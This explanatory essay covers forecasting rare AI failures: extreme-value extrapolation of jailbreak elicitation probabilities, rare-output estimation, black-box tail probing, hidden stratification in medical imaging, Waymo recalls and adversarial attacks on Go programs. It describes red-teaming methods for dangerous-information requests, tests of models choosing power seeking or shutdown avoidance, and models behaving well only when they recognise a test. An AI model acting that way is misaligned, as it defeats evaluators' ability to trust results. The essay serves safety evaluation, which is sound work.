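Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in large samples. Its central theorem is that if the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as samples grow, that shape belongs to one of three families. One family covers tails with a fixed upper limit, another covers power-law tails, and the third, the Gumbel family, covers tails that fall roughly exponentially, such as that of the normal distribution. A tester who knows the family needs to estimate only a few numbers from the highest values in a modest sample.

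For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding a large value x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x−μ)/β).

The logarithm of S therefore falls linearly as x rises. A value that is ten times rarer is always about 2.3β higher.

Jones and colleagues apply this to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. The score can take any value, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 1. The procedure is:

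1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of m test requests and convert them to scores.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all requests would score at least as high as number i.
3. Fit a line through these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score that one request in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of n requests.

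On this line, −ln p falls as a power of n. Suppose the first two rows below come from tests of 1,000 requests, and the rest are extrapolated from the line.

| How rare the request is | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.00001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

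Running the 1,000 test requests once each would almost certainly produce no failure. Among 100,000 requests in use, the riskiest would have about a 14% chance of failing. If the line holds throughout, the chance of at least one failure across all 100,000 is about 60%. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If −ln p for the 1-in-100 request were 20 instead of 16, the forecast for the riskiest of the 100,000 would be 28% instead of 14%.

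Jones and colleagues use an analogy with the scaling laws for training loss to argue that elicitation scores have a Gumbel tail, which the theorem does not prove. They expect a similar curve because searching through more requests for the worst one is, like training, a kind of optimisation. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

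Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests on each topic. Using four models, the researchers took 100 to 1,000 requests, forecast the result for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual result.

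The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as medical assistant. With each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so its forecast of extreme scores depended mostly on ordinary requests. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

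| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request for dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of such requests above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. For the worst request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of these probabilities were very small, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The line forecast too low a probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a system look safer than it is.

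Most of the tests on dangerous information used the probability of one chosen sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Many of the tails, but not all, were still roughly straight. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

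Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses only ten scores, that it gives no uncertainty range, and that their test and deployment requests came from the same distribution. Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The longest forecasts covered about three powers of ten, because checking longer ones would take millions or billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to real deployments with "only slightly more extrapolation", but going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six powers of ten, twice as many as their longest forecasts.

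### Estimates from internal values

Testers who can see a model's internal values can extrapolate from those instead of from its answers. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small model's top choice is a particular rare token, a task that Parulekar and Liu later took up. The inputs were random strings of, for example, Spanish words or Python code. Wu and Hilton ran the model 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, usually too few to produce the token even once.

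Their main method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record its final activations, the list of numbers from which it calculates a score for every token.
2. Find the direction in which the smallest unusual change to these activations would make the target token win, and split each recorded list into the part along that direction and the remainder.
3. Treat the two parts as independent and pair every directional part with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion artificial lists.
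4. Calculate the share of these lists that would produce the token.

Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 runs. If they are independent, the token appears once in 100 million runs. The recorded runs would contain about seven unusual examples of each part, but almost certainly no run with both. Pairing every recorded first part with every recorded second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, and the token appears in about 43 of them, which is the correct rate.

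The method assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent, but the split only makes them uncorrelated, so they can still depend on each other. The estimate will be too low if the two parts tend to be unusual together, and too high if they never are. When Wu and Hilton increased the number of runs, accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, so the error came from the independence assumption rather than a lack of data.

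On average, the method beat ordinary sampling but lost to both versions of importance sampling that Wu and Hilton tried. It beat both versions in only one of 24 combinations of model and input type, Spanish text in the one-layer model, and it lost there too when they used a different measure of error. They also adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

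Wu and Hilton still see promise in internal values because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives that string's probability, 1 in 2^256.

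#### Later work

Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with Wu and Hilton's method and found that Wu and Hilton's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens. The splitting method, however, can reach activations that no real text would produce. The comparison is also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

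In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities without sampling. Their method starts from the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. With about as much computing as 5,695 sampled runs, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%. That many runs would usually have produced no examples of the event. The method works well only on wide, untrained networks with random weights, because training gives the weights a structure that the calculation does not yet take into account.

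Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) return to importance sampling in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altering a model's weights to make a rare output more common. They tested the method on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, with events as rare as one in a billion.

### Severity and probability in commercial models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method for estimating how the probability of a failure falls as the failure becomes more severe. RareTrap needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

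RareTrap turns a random list of 200 numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a small "surrogate" model's numerical representations of tokens. It then applies subset simulation, scoring each prompt by the severity of the response. One measure of severity was response length, since a model that fails to stop wastes computing power. The next table shows results for four models given prompts from the same surrogate.

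| Model | Length that 1 in 10 responses reach | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Share that reach 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3,706 | 20,000 or more | 20,000 or more | 1.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 637 | 1,267 | 20,000 or more | 0.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 330 | 562 | 20,000 or more | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 878 | 1,719 | 8,118 | 0.034% |

The estimates took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts per model. Eshra and colleagues checked four cases against direct counts and found that the averages agreed, but they did not check much rarer events.

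These percentages are not failure rates in normal use, because people do not write prompts this way. Using a different surrogate could change an estimate by up to a factor of 100. When the prompts came from Nemotron's own token representations, its rate rose from 0.93% to 54.5%. Claude's provider also blocked 73% of the starting prompts with a safety filter.

#### A tail that jumps

Extrapolation can fail badly, as it did for Nemotron's response lengths. One in ten responses reached 637 tokens, and one in a hundred reached 1,267, about twice as long. If the length kept doubling with each power of ten, a response of 20,000 tokens would occur about once in a million prompts. Responses that long actually occurred more than 9,000 times as often.

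Of the responses that passed 1,267 tokens, 93% reached 20,000. A likely reason is that a model rarely stops once it has begun to repeat itself. Responses that end normally contain little information about how often this happens. This is not a direct test of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which concern elicitation probabilities rather than response lengths, but all such extrapolation assumes that the most extreme cases continue the pattern of the less extreme ones.

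### Failures with an unusual trigger

Extrapolation also fails when a rare kind of input causes failures that ordinary inputs don't. Suppose that one request in 50,000 in the worked example contains a phrase that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, while 100,000 requests in use have an 86% chance of including it. The forecast for the worst of those 100,000 requests would still be 14%. Fitting the line better would not help, because the scores of the other requests do not depend on the phrase. The forecast would also be too low for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

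Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish this error from two others. Chance differences in the highest test scores affect every forecast and, with the usual method, tend to make it slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. Even the normal distribution, which belongs to the Gumbel family, has a tail that is only approximately straight over a limited range.

They also measured the error on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The score was based on the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

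### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits it better. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment. They fit a line to the highest test scores and adjust the model's weights to reduce

Σ w_j × (forecast of the j-th highest deployment score − actual score)²,

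where the weights w_j give each power of ten in deployment size equal importance.

A model could lower this error by becoming more dangerous, because raising its test scores also corrects a forecast that is too low. In one run without a safeguard and with a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a score.

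The main language experiment was a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. About three of every 935 prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained on, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training only to lower the risk. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely.

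In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid in which a few layouts contained many traps. The method cut the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but ordinary training on the task cut it 15-fold. The method did better only after a further correction to both sets of forecasts, which brought the reductions to 52-fold for the method and 26-fold for ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changed the model as little as possible cut the squared error about threefold.

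A trained model might also lower its scores without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

The method can only straighten the part of the tail that its training prompts cover. Both main experiments included the rare attacks or layouts in training and tested new examples of the same kinds. A trigger that nobody thought to include would still make the forecast wrong. Training also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so the method is most useful when a developer will need many later forecasts from small tests.

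### When the users change

A forecast can also fail because the mix of requests changes after the test. Suppose an effective way of phrasing harmful requests spreads online and makes every risky request in the worked example ten times as common. The worst of 100,000 requests would then be as risky as the worst of a million was before. Its elicitation probability would be 37% instead of 14%, even though the model had not changed.

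Schwarzer and Niekum simulated such a shift in the password game by testing only on the mildest family of prompts and deploying on the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same shift reduced the error as much as before, but it required examples of the prompts that users would send later. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions of requests can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore cannot rule out the problem by checking that test requests look like real ones on average.

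Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue to measure elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as requests arrive. This would detect a gradual change in users, and a group of scores far above the forecast's fitted line would reveal a new kind of risky request. It would not warn of a trigger that causes a serious failure the first time someone uses it.

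## When a good record in common cases misleads

A failure rate is an average over the cases used to measure it. Even an accurate one can be a poor guide to how often a system will fail for one group of patients, during a power cut, or on a kind of road it has never driven on.

### Averages that hide groups

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied unlabelled groups of cases on which a model did much worse than it did overall. In their most worrying example, a model looked for pneumothorax in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain.

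A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and found that 80% did. The table gives the model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

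| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The model had apparently learned to detect drains as well as collapsed lungs. Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. A hospital that wanted to find untreated cases should have expected an AUC of about 0.77, even if the developers' overall figure of 0.87 was accurate.

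A second model, which looked for hip fractures, found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set. It found only 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type that made up 13% of all the fractures but about seven of the model's 12 misses. It also found only 90% of subtle fractures, but there were just 38 of them, so the true figure could be from about 75% to 97%. Measuring reliability within a group takes as many cases from that group as measuring a whole system's reliability takes in total. If a test of 1,000 cases includes ten from some group and the system gets all ten right, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in that group is still 26%.

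A hidden group can be common. Among abnormal X-rays of bones and joints, 11% showed metal implants, and a model recognised those very well (AUC 0.98). It did much worse on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76), which appeared in 43% of the abnormal X-rays, probably because the signs are subtle and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

#### Looking for groups nobody has labelled

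Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label them, but they will miss any they did not think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may not notice a group with only a few cases. A program can cluster the images by the model's internal representations and look for clusters with many errors.

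Clustering worked well for the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It hardly worked for degenerative joint disease, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason why clustering can fail. During training, a network learns to ignore differences that don't matter to the diagnosis, such as X-ray machine settings. If one of those differences causes errors anyway, the affected images may not be close together in the network's internal representation. Methods that look for unusual images can also fail, because a slight change in how a machine takes images can reduce accuracy without making any image look unusual.

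Once developers know the groups, they can train for them. A method called GroupDRO chooses the model that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g),

so training concentrates on the worst group instead of the average. Other methods need fewer group labels. They give more weight to examples that a first version of the model got wrong, or retrain only the network's last layer. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these methods still need some knowledge of the groups, and that the information hospitals have to hand does not always match the groups in which a model fails. A record of each patient's age and sex would not have revealed the problem with chest drains.

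### Failures with a shared cause

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. If it is unclear whether a car can go safely, the car can request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars.

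According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that Waymo suspended service citywide until Sunday evening.

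Remote help can break down quickly when many cars need it at once. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes a minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours, the assistants receive 500 requests an hour and can handle 1,200. In a power cut, each car might ask after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can still handle only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 50 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, one receiving help and 44 waiting in the road.

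The stopped cars can then block one another, as some robotaxis did, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the cars and their remote assistants treat each car as independent.

Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but exposure to this risk should be counted in large power cuts, not miles. Waymo reports that its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Even if the fleet had been through five large ones without trouble, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of trouble in the next would be 45%.

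Cars in a fleet can also fail together because they run similar software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, describes five cases on 19 April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, that does not make the next driver misread it. Seven cars with the same fault are closer to one observation than to seven, and a day on which all seven do well is also weaker evidence of reliability than seven independent successes would be.

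After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This should prevent the same backlog, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. A company can reduce the risk of other shared failures by simulating the whole fleet and its remote assistants under strain, and by installing new software on a few cars at a time.

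### New conditions and new software

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued several recalls over situations its cars had handled badly. Four concerned school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. Waymo owns the cars and can update them itself, so a recall usually means a change to their software or to where they may drive.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights to let children on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. The fault appeared with new software rather than in a new place.

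The cars had long included a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous on its own, so the miles driven with earlier software did not reveal the problem.

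The first known case was on 22 September, and police issued 12 citations for such cases over the next two months. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, but the update may not have solved the problem. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

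Waymo told the regulator that the fault had caused no collisions. This is only weak reassurance, because after twelve violations without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a violation ends in a collision is 22%.

#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, but kept going. The fault was therefore in the car's response to the water, and better sensors would not have fixed it.

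The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so this weakness may have gone unnoticed for years while the cars drove mostly on dry roads. On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It had not finished a permanent fix when it filed the report. According to the Miami Herald, Waymo also paused its service in Atlanta after a car stopped in flood water.

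#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the incidents in Phoenix and again after those in the Bay Area. It traced the Bay Area incidents to some cars failing to recognise the construction zone and some giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards. New software addressed both problems, and Waymo began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later, but Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an incident involving three cars to 5 November. If both describe the same event,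 Potter's date puts it before the update, so it doesn't show whether the update worked.

California then imposed its ban, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city. Potter reports that before lifting the ban, the state wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

#### How these incidents fit with the crash record

| Recall | Cars affected | Failure | First response |
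|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off before the bus had finished | New software |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed lanes | Pause in freeway rides, then new software |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | More than 4,400 | Entered closed lanes again | Software change, then a pause in freeway rides |

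These incidents are consistent with Waymo's finding that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

The low crash rate seems to carry over from one city to another. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark in all five areas it compares, with reductions from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. In Atlanta the reduction was 87%, although the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so the absence of serious crashes could easily be luck. Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, most of which are not in the comparison.

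Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, suggests testing cars separately in exceptional conditions. Manufacturers would list situations in which the normal rules of driving may not apply, then demonstrate what their cars do in each and what happens when a car is unsure. Millions of ordinary miles would then no longer obscure the results for school buses and construction zones.

Such a list can still miss an unusual sequence of events. Waymo's other recall in November followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer. A test with the officer in plain sight might not have revealed the fault. The school bus case also shows why developers need to repeat every test after each release, even those of features they have not changed.

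### Records earned under supervision

When a person supervises a system and corrects its mistakes, the record measures their combined performance. A trip counts as safe even if the car would have crashed without its driver's help.

Suppose a car makes e dangerous errors per million miles, the driver corrects a share c of them, and every error that the driver misses causes a crash. The crash rate is then

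e × (1 − c) with the driver, and e without.

The share c is unlikely to stay constant as the car improves. A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes expects mistakes and gets practice at handling them, but after months without having to step in, the same driver has little reason to watch closely. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more after the first half-hour. The following invented figures show how this could affect a car's record.

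| Errors per million miles | Share the driver corrects | Crashes per million miles with the driver | Crashes per million miles without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 |

The car improves a hundredfold, but its crash rate with a driver stays the same. The supervised record therefore shows neither the improvement nor how dangerous the car would be without the driver. In the last row, removing the driver would still make crashes ten times as common.

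Corrections also prevent developers from seeing what the car would have done next. After a driver steers away from a parked truck, developers can only use simulation to estimate whether the car would have braked in time, scraped the truck or swerved into traffic.

#### Waymo's "false summit" and Tesla's approach

In August 2026, Waymo described the approach of improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". It argued that driving without a human "reveals novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". On this view, a system matures only once it is solely responsible for the driving.

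Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as a criticism of Tesla, which is trying to develop Full Self-Driving this way. Tesla trains the system on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. The argument for this approach is that a large fleet of customers' cars covers many miles in varied places and weather, so it will encounter a rare situation sooner than a small driverless fleet, and that driver takeovers help engineers find moments they should examine.

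This is a good argument for using supervised miles to find failures, but a weaker one for using them to estimate how often an unsupervised car would crash. That estimate requires knowing how many errors the drivers corrected and what would have happened if they hadn't.

The best evidence for Waymo's position is its low crash rate over 271.3 million driverless miles. The freeway incidents partly support its argument, since they happened in driverless service after Waymo had judged the cars ready for it. But they also show that a car built from the start to drive alone can fail repeatedly in the same kind of situation. Waymo still relies on supervised driving to find faults, and during the freeway pause it has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

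Public crash data cannot yet settle the argument, because only Waymo publishes data on enough driverless miles for a comparison. Even if Waymo had a lower crash rate, that would not show that Tesla's approach cannot work, because the companies also differ in sensors, maps and choice of roads.

#### Remote assistants make mistakes too

Waymo's driverless record also includes some human help. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026 in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

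In this case human help caused the failure. People at the scene did no better, since five other vehicles also passed the bus. The case also makes Waymo's software update harder to judge, because some violations after the update may have come from wrong advice instead of the original fault. Waymo's record depends on both its software and its assistants, and might change if each assistant had to help more cars.

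#### Estimating what supervisors miss

A company can measure how well supervision catches errors by planting some, where this is safe. Suppose an editor reviews the work of a translation system, and the company secretly adds 50 mistakes. If the editor finds 45 of them, c, the share of errors caught, is about 90%. If the editor also finds 90 of the system's own mistakes, the system probably made about 100, and the editor missed about ten. The estimate of c is too high if the planted mistakes are easier to notice than real ones.

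On public roads, where planting dangerous errors in a car would be unacceptable, a company can instead withdraw supervision gradually, starting with a few cars on easy routes at low speeds.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

A failure rate weights each situation by how often it occurs in ordinary use. An attacker can choose the situation, so the relevant figure for attacks is the highest chance of failure an attacker can find, however rare that situation is in ordinary use.

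Go is a clear example, because the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed version of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while it was behind under the computer scoring rules used in the experiment. Go players objected that KataGo would have won under ordinary human scoring. The researchers then trained a second attacker that did not depend on this difference in scoring. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

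The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. The same strategy beat other strong programs without further training. A human expert also learned it and, without a computer's help, used it to beat top programs consistently.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Neither side in those games had much reason to build such rings, so KataGo presumably got little practice at defending one. Even an excellent record against ordinary opponents would not have revealed the weakness.

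Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One trained the program on positions that people had constructed from known attacks. Another trained the program and new attackers in alternating rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks used variations of the same ring.

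A robust Go program may still be possible despite these results. But Go should be an easier case than most, because its rules are fixed, a program can practise without limit, and every win or loss is clear. A chatbot or a fraud detector has to deal with people looking for weaknesses in a much larger space of possible inputs.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

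### How far walking and language support optimism

Nearly every child learns to walk and talk despite making a huge number of mistakes, but this does not show that any system will become reliable with enough practice. The comparison holds best where practice is abundant and mistakes do little harm.

Infants who fall 17 times an hour get immediate feedback and can usually stand up and try again. A child who says "goed" is just as easy to understand as one who says "went", and will hear the correct form many more times. If a learner needs n failures to master something, and each failure does an average harm of C, the total harm is n × C. For a toddler's falls or a child's verbs, C is close to zero, so n can be in the thousands. For serious car crashes or surgical errors, C is so large that even a small n is unacceptable.

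Feedback can also arrive too late or not at all. An infant knows about a fall at once, but a doctor who misses a tumour may not find out for years, and a bank may never learn that it turned down a customer who would have repaid a loan. In such cases a system can gain a lot of experience without learning which of its decisions were wrong.

Infants, too, have a better safety record than they would if adults didn't supervise them and limit where they can walk. Adults put gates across stairs and hold a child's hand near a road. In the experiments with drop-offs, an experimenter caught the new walkers who stepped over the edge.

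Simulation can also let systems in other fields make mistakes without serious consequences, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the dangerous situation and the behaviour of the people in it. A robot's leg slipping on a step is easier to simulate than a police officer and a line of confused drivers at a junction without power.

Language gives another reason for optimism, because learners can handle some rare cases, such as the phrase "a beautiful five days", by applying what they learned from common ones. This works less well for exceptions and isolated facts. The Go results also show that even a system that is superhuman overall can have a major weakness.

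The analogy is therefore encouraging for a robot that sorts soft parcels, since it can practise all day, detect a dropped parcel at once, and pick it up again. It is much less encouraging for an aircraft control system or a power grid, where the first serious failure may be a disaster and the failures that matter are too rare to learn from in ordinary operation.

### When common-case performance is enough

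For many uses, a good record in common cases is all that anyone needs. Suppose a success is worth v and a failure costs c on average. Using the system is worthwhile if

(1 − f) × v > f × c, or f < v/(v + c),

where f is the failure rate. A music recommendation that pleases the listener might be worth as much as a bad one costs in wasted time. The system is then worth using as long as it is right more than half the time. If a failure costs 999 times as much as a success is worth, the failure rate has to be below 0.1%.

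Checking each result can make a much higher failure rate acceptable. If a model drafts a reply that would take five minutes to write, and reading the draft takes one minute, the model saves time on average as long as more than one draft in five is usable. This assumes that the reader notices every bad draft, but readers are more likely to miss bad drafts when they are rare.

The calculation also requires c to be a fair average. It fails if one mistake in a million could cost more than all the others combined, or if a single fault could affect every user on the same day. It can also hide which users the mistakes harm. A speech recogniser that works for 98% of customers may be profitable even if most of the other 2% share an accent that it always gets wrong.

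The same system can therefore be reliable enough for one use and not for another. A model that finds 98% of hip fractures could help decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, provided the radiologist still reads them all promptly. If a hospital used it to send patients home without a second look, the 9% of cervical fractures it misses would matter far more than its average detection rate.
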